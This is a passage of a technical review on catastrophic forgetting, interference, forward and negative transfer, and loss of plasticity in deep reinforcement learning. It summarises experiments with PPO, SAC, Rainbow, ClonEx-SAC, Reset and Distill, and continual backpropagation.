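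Caccia and colleagues also found that methods with more disagreement among their gradients, measured by the variance of the gradients within a batch, tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.75. This fits the dot-product account, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing the disagreement caused the better performance.

The changed door key is mostly a conflict. If the grid looks the same before and after the change, the agent has to respond to the same view by fetching the yellow key at first and the blue key later. A policy with memory could try one key and fetch the other if the door stays shut. However, much of the task doesn't change. The agent still has to avoid walls, carry a key to the door and walk on to the goal. If it loses these abilities while learning to use the blue key, the cause is interference.

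Changed friction is harder to classify. A walking robot usually senses its joint positions and speeds but not the friction of the ground, so the same reading may require a firm push on dry ground and a gentle one on ice. These actions conflict in principle, but a cautious gait may work tolerably on both surfaces. If the robot has a memory, it can also work out the friction within a few steps by comparing its commands with the resulting movements. Even if the best action stays the same, the robot may now cover less ground and earn less reward, in which case the critic has conflicting targets for the same observation but the actor does not.

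The score on the old task can drop because of interference or because the two tasks conflict. Experimenters can separate these causes by training one network on both environments at once. If it does well on both, a suitable set of weights exists, and any drop under sequential training comes from interference. If it does well on both only when given a task label, the tasks conflict.

### What reinforcement learning adds

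The forgetting described so far could also occur in an image classifier. Kessler and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that each contained two digits, first to name the top digit and then the bottom one. Classifiers that used the same output for both tasks forgot the first task almost completely, even with established methods against forgetting. Reinforcement learning adds three mechanisms that can make the forgetting more severe and harder to reverse.

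An agent can correct its errors only in states that still appear in its training data. After the move to the second room, a purely on-policy agent has no data that would push its weights back toward the old values, while an off-policy agent can still correct old errors until its buffer no longer holds old transitions. The same problem occurs within a single environment. If the critic underestimates a good action, the agent avoids it and may never discover the error, whereas the agent tries a bad action that the critic overestimates in a state it visits, and so discovers that error.

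Bootstrapping then passes errors from one state to another. In a corridor of three states, A, B and C, an agent earns a reward of 1 when it leaves C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. If training elsewhere lowers the estimate for C to 0.5, the next update at B uses the target 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once B's estimate reaches 0.45, updates at A use the target 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The estimates for A and B were correct, and the stored records of what happened there are still accurate, but training on those records now makes the estimates wrong. Practice at C would correct the errors, because the target there is the reward itself.

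*DisCor* (2020) proposes reducing such errors by estimating how wrong each bootstrapped target is likely to be and giving less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. In the corridor, this would give less weight to the updates at A and B until the estimate for C had recovered.

If $\lambda$ is close to 1, an error in one state's value should spread less easily in PPO than in SAC, because PPO then relies less on its critic. However, PPO has no old data to correct the error with.

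Finally, a damaged policy collects worse data. An agent that no longer picks up the key never reaches the room behind the door, so it gets no practice there and may also forget what it knew about that room. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed this link between an agent's behaviour and its future data. It found that the link can make learning stall at one performance plateau after another, so that the agent learns one thing at a time even where learning several at once would be better.

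Small changes in the critic can alter the data the agent collects. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny shift in the estimates may change which action it takes. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes earlier work on this "policy churn", in which the preferred action changed in a large share of states after only a few updates.

### Interference within a single game

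Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for interference within single games, which most researchers had treated as single tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, their agent stopped improving at a score of 6,600. They copied the agent and started every episode of the copy at the point where the original had got stuck. The copy trained only on what came after that point, with updates that could not affect the original, and reached scores of up to 14,500. The original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so a failure to explore doesn't explain why it got stuck.

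When the experiment was repeated across the whole set of Atari games with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, the second agent raised the score in 75% of the games. The median gain was 25%, compared with 17% for plain DQN. Training a single Rainbow agent for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gave no more than 7.4%.

These controls make it unlikely that the second agent did better merely because of the extra weights and training time. But the experiment changes two things at once, because the second agent has its own weights and also practises only in the later part of the game, always starting from the same favourable position. When Fedus and colleagues started it from a variety of high-scoring positions instead, the median gain fell to 11.9%, although scores improved in a larger share of the games.

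A second experiment better isolates the network's effect. Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, trained the agent on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They held the targets fixed during each measurement, so bootstrapping could not carry errors between segments. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. Breakout also showed strong interference, although it looks like one simple, repetitive task.

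All these agents had replay buffers, which are meant to mix old and new experience. Rainbow, however, samples transitions with large errors more often. In Montezuma's Revenge, it first trained almost entirely on the opening segment and later alternated between segments. Sampling transitions uniformly does not necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that spends a long time in a new part of the game fills the buffer with data from there.

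An experiment by Bengio and colleagues seems at first to contradict these findings. They trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update on one state changed the errors for states up to 30 steps earlier or later. With accurate, fixed targets, the update also reduced the errors for neighbouring states. With Q-learning's own bootstrapped targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large, and the networks behaved rather like tables, memorizing each state separately.

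One proposed cause of forgetting is that bootstrapping gives neighbouring states inconsistent targets. Take six states in a row, with no rewards and no discounting, so that the target for each state is the estimate for the next one. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, every estimate with a successor is too low, so an update that raises one and spreads to the others improves them too. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate in sign, and an update that spreads to all the states improves only about half of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents whose states overlapped strongly and whose errors often changed sign performed much worse.

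Fedus and colleagues found a great deal of interference, even though a network that resembles a lookup table should be fairly safe from it. Bengio and colleagues measured how much a single update helps nearby states, while Fedus and colleagues measured the total effect that training has on distant parts of a game. An agent can therefore gain little from overlap between neighbouring states and still lose a lot of performance in other parts of the game.

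The table-like behaviour may not extend to on-policy methods. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found weak interference in value-based agents. But in networks trained with policy gradients, as PPO's actor is, it found that an update on one state had a large effect on the policy in other states. That could help a PPO actor generalize faster but also make it more likely to lose old skills. The finding doesn't show how SAC compares, because SAC trains its actor through its critics.

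Liu and colleagues tested whether interference is associated with worse performance. After each update, they measured how much the squared prediction error had risen on a varied sample of past transitions, and they averaged the worst tenth of these increases over training. They compared this average with the agent's drops below its best earlier performance. Their agents learned either to balance a pole on a cart or to swing up a two-part pendulum, with different buffer and network sizes. The two measures correlated strongly among 360 agents that computed their targets from a frozen copy of the critic, called a target network.

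Agents with target networks showed less interference than agents without them. An earlier study, *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020), found that a target network greatly increased interference in one setting and helped in another, so its effect depends on the problem. Liu and colleagues also found more interference in networks with larger hidden layers, whereas Bengio and colleagues found less overlap in larger networks. These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues counted only harmful effects, while Bengio and colleagues measured any overlap.

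Liu and colleagues also trained agents to make their gradients point in similar directions, which should prevent interference if the first-order formula is accurate. This reduced interference far less than training the network to keep its errors low after several future updates. The dot product in the formula describes the effect of a single small update, while forgetting builds up over thousands of updates.

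Large language models trained by reinforcement learning show similar effects. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) examined models that act as agents, for example on a simulated shopping site. If a failed attempt and a successful one have similar internal representations, an update that makes the failure less likely also makes the success less likely, much as lowering $w_1$ for the new state lowered the estimate for the old one. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual maths and coding problems during a single training run. The models lost some of their earlier gains and did not recover them, but replay reduced this forgetting.

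### Whether similarity protects the old task

One might expect an agent to forget less if the new task resembles the old one. The linear example suggests otherwise. Suppose the features of the two states are arrows of length 1 with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and some set of weights fits both. If the agent starts with weights that fit the old state and then trains fully on the new one, the error in the old estimate is proportional to

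$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi.$$

The sine reflects how inaccurate the old weights are for the new state, and so how much they have to change. The cosine reflects how much of that change carries over to the old state. At 0° the states are identical and there is nothing to learn, while at 90° they share nothing, so the change does not affect the old state. The error is largest at 45°, which is the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

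*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites a proof that 45° is also the worst case in linear regression on two tasks. Among the other theoretical work it reviews, some results also suggest that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, but one set of bounds suggests that it is more severe when tasks are dissimilar.

The disagreement arises partly because tasks can be similar in more than one way. For example, two environments can look identical but require opposite actions. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) trained two-layer networks to imitate two "teacher" networks in turn. The teachers could differ in the features they extracted from the input or in how they turned those features into an output. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity when the tasks relied on similar features, but the two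 kinds of similarity interacted in complicated ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) also treats input similarity and output similarity as separate influences.

Evidence from reinforcement learning is scarce. Graham (2023) tested the question with tabular Q-learning in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that appeared online in 2026. The agent had to cross a network of paths from west to east in as few steps as possible, ideally by a shortcut through the centre. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and another 2,500 on a version with a rearranged centre, then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of change.

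The results varied widely, with the number of steps on the original network changing by thousands in some cases, but Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity. In the two simpler settings, average forgetting was high for the most similar networks and rose again for very different ones, the opposite of what the linear example predicts. However, few networks were at either extreme, and the pattern did not appear in the most complex setting.

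Graham's design would have made a real effect hard to detect. It measured forgetting as the absolute difference in steps, so an agent that improved on the old network counted as having forgotten as much as one that got worse by the same number of steps. The similarity score was based on the shapes and positions of the paths, but only the connections affected the agent. The agent also chose its moves partly at random during the test. With the thesis's settings, an agent with perfectly accurate values, standing 20 steps from the goal, would choose a move toward the goal over a move away from it only about 56% of the time. Much of the variation in path length may therefore have been unrelated to forgetting.

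Because the study uses a table, it also cannot establish whether similarity protects a neural network from interference, even if the experiment is run flawlessly. An update to one table entry leaves all the others unchanged until bootstrapping carries the new value to them. The old skill suffers only from conflicts, where both networks of paths use the same entry but need different values for it. The table has none of the overlap between features that produces the effect in the linear example.

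Forgetting often depends on which task is learned first, so similarity between the tasks, which is the same in either order, can't fully explain it. In Breakout, Fedus and colleagues found that training on later segments of the game harmed performance on earlier ones more than the reverse. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and open-ended chat, one after the other, forgot much more when chat came first.

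## When earlier learning helps or hinders in the new environment

An agent that moves to a new environment keeps its actor and critic. It may also keep stored transitions, an old policy to explore with and, in some algorithms, a learned model of the environment's dynamics. The change can make some of these wrong and leave others intact, so the agent may start with both useful and harmful knowledge.

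### What the agent can carry over

The table shows what stays valid after three kinds of change. A change of body has its own column because it affects almost every movement and may alter the number of joints.

| | New rewards | New dynamics | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Right where the best action is the same | Right where the old action still works | Right only if similar movements still work |
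| Critic | Wrong wherever the changed rewards lie ahead | Wrong wherever the changed part lies ahead | Wrong almost everywhere |
| Stored transitions | Next states right, rewards outdated | Outdated in the changed part | Mostly outdated |
| Exploration behaviour | Useful if it still reaches relevant states | Useful if it still reaches relevant states | Useful only if the body still moves sensibly |
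| Model of the dynamics | Right | Wrong only in the changed part | Wrong for most movements |

The critic is the easiest component to invalidate because each of its values depends on everything that follows. If the goal at the end of a corridor disappears, the value of every state in the corridor changes. A model of the dynamics predicts one step at a time, so changing which key opens a door makes it wrong only about that door. Exploration behaviour can help even when it doesn't solve the new task. For example, a policy that moves a robot's gripper toward the objects can collect useful data even if it then does the wrong thing with them.

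PPO normally carries over only its two networks, because it can't train on stored data or on data that an old policy collects while exploring. SAC can use everything in the table except the model, which neither algorithm has.

Balloch argues that a model of the environment should help an agent adapt, because a small change in the environment can require a very different policy. In practice, the model is accurate mainly in states that the old policy often visited, so it may help little when the new policy has to pass through other states.

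Balloch compared PPO with two algorithms that learn a model. Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories that a neural network simulates, and WorldCloner learns explicit rules for what each action does in the grid. After the keys were swapped, both algorithms recovered faster than PPO. After the lava became harmless, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, but Dreamer never found the shortcut. Each average comes from only three runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but Dreamer's failure fits the commuter example.

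### Which parts of SAC speed up learning

Even a component that is wrong in the new environment may be a better starting point than random weights. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) tested this for each part of SAC. They used all 100 ordered pairs of the ten Continual World tasks, including each task paired with itself. After SAC had learned the first task in a pair, they carried one component over to the second and reset the rest, with ten runs per pair.

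To transfer a network, they kept its hidden layers and replaced the output layer. To transfer exploration, they let the old policy choose the actions for the first 10,000 steps, when SAC normally acts at random. They measured forward transfer by the area under the learning curve, with 0 meaning that the agent learned no faster than one trained from scratch.

| Carried over | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
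|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

The remaining pairs showed no clear effect. The critic contributed more than the other two components together, probably because SAC's actor learns about reward only through the critics. Critics that start with random weights give even a good actor misleading gradients until they have learned something about the task. The three separate effects add up to the effect of carrying over everything, so the components did not strengthen or weaken one another's effects. Wołczyk and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation for it.

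The critic helped only when it could change. With its hidden layers frozen and only the output layer trained, average transfer fell to −1.29, and the agent did worse than one trained from scratch in all 100 pairs. Freezing the first two of the four hidden layers gave −0.36, while freezing the last two gave 0.07. The early layers needed to change more than the later ones, whereas in image recognition, developers often reuse a trained network's features for new tasks.

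Keeping the old output layers also affected transfer. Keeping the critic's lowered transfer from 0.20 to 0.15 and raised the number of harmed pairs from 5 to 19, while keeping the actor's raised transfer from 0.06 to 0.12. An old policy may contain movements that still work, but the critic's old output layer starts the new task with value estimates based on different rewards.

Keeping the old replay buffer was much more harmful. When the networks and exploration were also carried over, adding the buffer lowered average transfer from 0.35 to −0.59. The average was −0.71 for pairs of different tasks, which implies about 0.5 when a task was repeated. This agrees with the earlier finding that keeping the buffer helps on repeated tasks. When the task is different, old data take up part of every batch, and the critic has to keep fitting them while it learns the new task.

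Keeping the critic's outputs close to their old values had a similar effect, lowering transfer from 0.35 to −0.04. Applying the same constraint to the actor alone did not lower transfer, which was 0.37. These results are a good reason to let the critic forget in continual learning methods built on SAC.

### How ClonEx-SAC combines the best choices

After several tasks, an agent can explore a new one with any of its old policies. Wołczyk and colleagues compared ways of choosing among them on the full Continual World sequence, in which the agent learns the ten tasks twice. They first added each strategy to a method that protects important weights. Forward transfer was −0.14 both when the agent explored randomly and when it used only its most recent policy. It rose to 0.21 when the agent picked an old policy at random for each episode. The best result, 0.28, came when the agent tried every old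 policy on the new task and then explored with the one that earned the highest return.

That strategy barely helped sequential fine-tuning, raising transfer from 0.20 to 0.21, probably because the network had already forgotten its old policies and had nothing useful to explore with. Exploring with an old policy for too long also hurt learning. In the experiments with pairs of tasks, 44 pairs did worse than an agent trained from scratch when the old policy explored for 50,000 steps, compared with 7 pairs with 10,000 steps.

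ClonEx-SAC combines the choices that worked best. An extra loss trains the actor to imitate its old behaviour on earlier tasks, and the old policy with the highest return does the initial exploration. The critic is not protected against forgetting, and both networks get a new output layer for each task. On the full sequence, ClonEx-SAC reached a final average success rate of 87%, compared with 80% for PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task. Forward transfer was 0.54 for ClonEx-SAC and 0.18 for PackNet.

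Wołczyk and colleagues also raised the benchmark's target for forward transfer from 0.46 to 0.55, to allow for better exploration. ClonEx-SAC almost reached it.

However, much of the gain seems to depend on tasks being repeated. When the agent went through the ten tasks only once, ClonEx-SAC finished at 86% and PackNet at 84%. With a single pass, choosing the best old policy for exploration raised forward transfer only from 0.41 to 0.44, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated sequence. In the second half of the repeated sequence, the agent can search its old policies for one that already solves the task, which is easier than adapting a policy from a different task.

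Imitating old behaviour helped in both versions. It made almost no difference to transfer in the pairs of tasks, but over the ten tasks transfer was 0.41 with imitation and 0.31 with sequential fine-tuning. An agent that keeps several skills can build on whichever suits the next task, instead of relying mainly on the latest one as a forgetting agent must.

All of this concerns SAC, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that other algorithms might behave differently. PPO's actor relies less on its critic than SAC's does, so carrying over a good critic may matter less.

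### Losing a skill before reaching the place where it is needed

Forgetting can also cancel the benefit of earlier training while the agent is learning a single new task. Suppose a robot can already pick up an object, but its new task requires it to open a drawer first. Early in training it can't open the drawer, so all its data come from that stage of the task. Training on those data changes weights that the picking skill also depends on. By the time the robot can open the drawer, it has to relearn how to pick up the object.

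Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this effect with both PPO and SAC. They illustrate it with an agent that walks to the right along a line to fetch an apple and then walks back to the left. The agent observes $o=-c$ on the way out and $o=c$ on the way back, and it steps to the right with probability

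$$\pi(\text{right}\,|\,o) = \sigma(w\,o + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent has already learned the way back, but not the way out.

A gradient step on the way out changes both $w$ and $b$. For every unit by which it raises $w\,o+b$ there, it changes the same quantity on the way back by

$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

If $c=1$, this is zero, and learning the way out does not affect behavior on the way back. If $c=0.1$, the two observations are almost the same, and 98% of the push to the right carries over to the way back, where the agent should go left. In the experiments, the agent did forget more when $c$ was small. It also forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it trained longer before it reached the apple and could practise the return.

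The same thing happened in Montezuma's Revenge. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained a PPO agent only on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, with a bonus for exploration, and then on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, the agent began to reach Room 7 again and its success rate there started to recover, but never returned to its original level. When an extra loss kept the agent close to its old behaviour in the later rooms, its success rate in Room 7 stayed stable, and it learned the whole game faster and scored higher.

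With SAC, the benefit of earlier training almost disappeared. A robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. Although the agent could already do the last two stages, it learned the full task no faster than an agent starting from scratch. When it also rehearsed its old behaviour, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

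Just keeping the transitions from earlier training in SAC's replay buffer also helped here, although old data had been very harmful in the pairs of different tasks. It probably helped because the old transitions came from stages that were also part of the new task, so they were still accurate.

A small flaw in the initial policy can lead to the same problem, as happened in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that other researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game well, using 115 billion of its moves. The network scored about 5,000 points, but it copied AutoAscend imperfectly and rarely left the first level. Further training with a version of PPO therefore took place mostly on that level, and the network's score fell and didn't recover.

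A penalty discouraged the agent from moving away from its original policy, as measured by the KL divergence in the states it was visiting. With this penalty, the agent scored over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network in this setting, because it could keep improving through reinforcement learning without first losing what it had copied.

Even the successful agent had trouble keeping its skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in NetHack that brings no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment later. Early in training the agent never reached the puzzle, so the penalty didn't apply there. An alternative loss, calculated on AutoAscend's own games, preserved the skill because those games included the puzzle. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, the penalty failed completely because it kept the agent close to its old policy in early states where that policy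 had never been trained.

Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that if the old policy is poor, a loss that preserves it prevents the agent from improving. Their networks were also small by the standards of language models. The NetHack network had 33 million weights, and none had over a billion.

### Recovering from a sudden change

An agent that keeps everything it knows can still adapt slowly if it doesn't try the right actions. Balloch tested plain PPO and ten versions with added exploration methods. The agents trained until most runs had mastered the task, and then the environment changed without warning. Recovery time was the number of steps an agent took to reach 95% of its best performance in the changed environment.

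The table gives average recovery times in millions of steps for five of the eleven agents:

| Agent | How it explores | Swapped key | Lava becomes deadly | Longer thigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Samples actions from its policy | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Adds random noise to the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | Earns a bonus for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
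| DIAYN | Practises a range of different behaviours | 1.52 | 3.65 | 1.66 |
| ICM | Earns a bonus when its predictions are wrong | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets was the most reliable of these methods. It had a large advantage for the walker with the longer thigh, where the new best movements are probably close to the old ones, so a little noise is enough to find them. DIAYN did equally well there, but RE3's bonus for variety didn't help. When the keys were swapped, no slight adjustment to fetching the yellow key would make the agent fetch the blue one, and RE3 recovered faster than plain PPO.

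ICM did badly in the grid worlds, even though seeking out surprising events seems like a good way to detect a change. It counts only surprises that result from the agent's own actions, so random events don't distract the agent. Balloch suggests that this may also lead the agent to ignore a change it did not cause.

These times exclude runs that never recovered, and they varied widely between runs. Plain PPO's average of 3.4 million steps for the longer thigh had a spread of 2.5 million. As in the earlier NovGrid experiment, there were no agents trained from scratch for comparison, so the results don't show how much the old knowledge contributed. When deadly lava replaced safe walls, all the methods performed similarly. Balloch suggests that so little of the old solution remained useful that the agents were learning what was almost a new task.

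Lava that becomes harmless poses a different problem, because the agent's reward doesn't drop as long as it keeps to the old detour. If crossing the lava takes three steps in a row and the trained policy chooses each with a probability of 1%, the agent will cross about once in a million attempts. PPO therefore gets almost no data about the shortcut, and its critic continues to assign the lava a low value. With SAC, old transitions that record lava as deadly would also hinder learning until new ones replaced them in the replay buffer.

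In Balloch's experiment, DIAYN found the shortcut, NoisyNets did not, and ICM and two other methods did not find it consistently. Recovery time is misleading in this case. Six of the eleven agents, including ICM, "recovered" after exactly 20,500 steps in every run. They presumably kept using the detour, which already counted as good performance. To tell whether an agent has adapted to a shortcut, an experimenter has to compare its reward with the best possible reward in the changed environment.

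### When a beginner does better

Earlier learning can make a new task harder to learn. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect, called negative transfer, in simulated robot-arm tasks in *Reset & Distill* (published in 2025 as *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*). They trained an agent to sweep an object into a hole, then to push an object around a wall, and finally to close a window, with 3 million steps for each task. Agents with no earlier training learned the wall task well with both SAC and PPO, but agents trained on the sweeping task first failed at it completely with either algorithm.

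Protection against forgetting can't explain this, because the agents used sequential fine-tuning, which leaves every weight free to change. A general loss of plasticity doesn't fit well either, because the agents did much better on the window task, which came last. Four methods for restoring plasticity also left success on the wall task far below a beginner's level. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which task came before.

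They then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks, half with SAC and half with PPO. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO, possibly because its policy may become nearly deterministic and keep repeating old movements in the new task. SAC's entropy target pushes its policy back toward randomness. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely caused negative transfer or were affected by it. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn after others, while sweeping tasks both harmed later tasks and were hard to learn after others.

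These results seem to contradict Wołczyk and colleagues, who found that carrying over SAC's networks and exploration harmed only one task pair in 100. Both findings can be true of SAC because the studies used different methods. Ahn and colleagues subtracted a beginner's final success rate from the experienced agent's, and they selected tasks on which beginners reached nearly perfect success. Earlier learning can hardly raise the final score on such tasks, so this measure reveals harm but almost no benefit. Wołczyk and colleagues measured the whole learning curve, so faster learning counted as a benefit too. They also used different task pairs, gave each task new output layers and let the old policy explore.

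A small study of simulated walking robots found that earlier learning both helped and hindered later training. In *Application of Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Salman (2025) trained a four-legged robot called Ant with SAC, then continued training on altered versions. For each version, five runs started from the same pretrained network and five started from scratch.

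Pretraining helped only when the legs changed slightly, with upper segments half as long and lower segments a quarter longer. Pretrained robots reached an average return of 4,769, compared with 3,250 for robots without pretraining, a 47% gain. But before any further training, the original policy had a return of only 684 on the altered body, about the same as an untrained robot on the original body. Testing the old policy without further training would therefore not have shown that it was a useful starting point.

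In a version with larger changes to the body, Salman moved the back legs closer together, turned their hip joints to swing up and down, and changed the lengths of the leg segments. Three of the five pretrained robots learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. The other two did about as well as robots without pretraining. Salman also tested the original body with added obstacles and a changed reward. There, pretraining lowered returns by 8% on a course with steps to climb and by 17% on a course with obstacles to walk around. The robots couldn't see the obstacles, which may have made it harder to adapt the old gait.

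The robots' movements suggest why the results differed. With slightly altered legs, three of the five beginners found a different gait from the original robot's, while all the pretrained robots kept the original gait, which worked better. When the alteration was strong, the beginners flipped onto their backs before moving forward, which no pretrained robot discovered. Pretraining seems to have confined the search to movements close to the old ones. These percentages are rough because there were only five runs per condition and a single pretrained network. Salman's significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat 500 test episodes as independent, although the episodes came from only five trained networks.

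If an old policy holds the search back, one remedy is to start again with random weights. Doing that in a single network would erase every earlier skill. Reset and Distill, the method that Ahn and colleagues propose, avoids this by using two actors. For each new task, an online actor and its critic start from random weights and learn with SAC or PPO. The trained online actor then generates data, and a separate offline actor learns to imitate it. The offline actor is the one that has to perform all the tasks at the end. It keeps its weights from task to task and minimizes

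$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{new data}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{online}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{offline}}\big) \;+\; \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{stored data}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{offline}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The first sum trains the offline actor on the new task, and the second preserves its behaviour on a small stored sample from each earlier task. SAC already has a replay buffer, but Ahn and colleagues found that reusing it for imitation could make the offline actor worse, because many of the buffer's actions came from earlier, less skilled policies.

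They tested the method on several task sequences, including one in which they expected severe negative transfer. For that sequence, they measured the average success rate right after training on each task and compared it with that of an agent trained from scratch. SAC with sequential fine-tuning scored 0.50 lower than the agent trained from scratch, and ClonEx-SAC scored 0.51 lower. ClonEx-SAC's forgetting score was only 0.005, so it retained what it had learned, but it failed to learn many of the tasks. With Reset and Distill, the gap for SAC was 0.04. PPO scored 0.62 lower than an agent trained from scratch when it used sequential fine-tuning, and 0.03 higher when it used Reset and Distill.

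The online learner must have no access to the old knowledge. Ahn and colleagues tested a related method that resets the network but gives it access to features learned on earlier tasks. The agent still struggled with the wall task after the sweeping task, but learned it when they removed that access as well.

Reset and Distill therefore gives up forward transfer to avoid negative transfer. Its online agent learns every task from scratch, even one identical to a task it has already mastered. On a sequence with little negative transfer, Reset and Distill reached about the same success rate as ClonEx-SAC, so resetting gave it no advantage there. Neither method predicts whether the old weights will help with the next task.

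## Loss of the ability to learn after repeated changes

After long training or many changes in the environment, a network may become worse than a newly initialized one at learning almost anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Starting again with random weights can therefore help even when no particular earlier task caused the problem.

### Telling it apart from forgetting and negative transfer

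An experimenter can test for forgetting by returning the agent to the old task. Testing for loss of plasticity requires a second agent with a fresh network, which trains on the new task for the same length of time. If the experienced agent does worse, the experimenter repeats the comparison with different earlier tasks. The deficit is negative transfer if it appears only after certain tasks, and loss of plasticity if it appears after any of them and grows with the amount of earlier training.

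Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject, define the loss as a difference in error on the latest task $T$:

$$C = L_T\big(\text{train}(\theta_{\text{used}})\big) - L_T\big(\text{train}(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

The used network and the fresh one get the same training algorithm and the same amount of training. If the used network ends with an error of 0.3 and the fresh one with 0.1, the loss of plasticity is 0.2. This difference alone would also include negative transfer, so the comparison across earlier tasks matters.

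An agent can both forget and lose plasticity. If its performance collapses, it has forgotten a good policy, and if it then can't relearn that policy with more practice, it has also lost plasticity.

An agent may also learn slowly because its own behaviour gives it poor data, even if its network can still learn well. A fresh agent in the same environment will collect different data, so the cleanest comparison trains both agents' networks on the same data. This is easier with an off-policy algorithm.

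### PPO on a floor that keeps changing

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that PPO can lose its ability to learn after repeated changes. They trained the simulated robot Ant to move forward quickly and efficiently, and changed the floor's friction to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00 every 2 million steps, so the robot had to adapt its gait each time. They ran each method 100 times.

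Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The experiment had no fresh agent on each new floor for comparison, but later floors were no harder on average than earlier ones, so the decline suggests a problem with the agent rather than the floors.

PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most experiments with this robot stop after about 3 million steps, which may be why earlier researchers rarely saw the collapse. The data an agent learns from keep shifting as its policy changes, so a network can lose plasticity even in a fixed environment.

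In the failing networks, the weights had grown and most units had become inactive. A unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every observation, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so training can't revive it unless changes in earlier layers push its input above zero again. The active units had also become more alike, so the network had less varied features to use in new learning.

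Part of the damage came from Adam, the method PPO normally uses to turn gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and takes a step proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

With the standard settings, each update keeps 90% of the old $m$ but 99.9% of the old $v$. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then jumps to 100. The numerator rises to 10.9 and the denominator to about 3.3, so the step is more than three times its usual size. If each update instead keeps 99% of both old averages, the same jump produces a step a fifth of the usual size.

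Dohare and colleagues tested this second setting, which they call tuned Adam. With it, PPO performed much better but still declined after the first two changes of friction. Adding L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls all weights toward zero, largely prevented the decline, but only when the penalty was strong. This kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

### How continual backpropagation renews a network

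The best results in that study came from continual backpropagation combined with a weaker L2 penalty. Continual backpropagation trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few of its least useful units with new ones. It measures a unit's usefulness by how strongly the unit influences the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while an inactive unit contributes nothing. Using the running average $u$ prevents a single unusual observation from determining whether a unit is replaced.

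After each gradient step, the algorithm goes through every hidden layer:

1. It adds 1 to the age of each unit and updates its usefulness $u$.
2. It counts the units that are old enough to replace. In the Ant experiments, a unit had to be more than 10,000 updates old.
3. It multiplies this count by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. With 256 eligible units and a rate of 0.0001, the total grows by 0.0256 per update.
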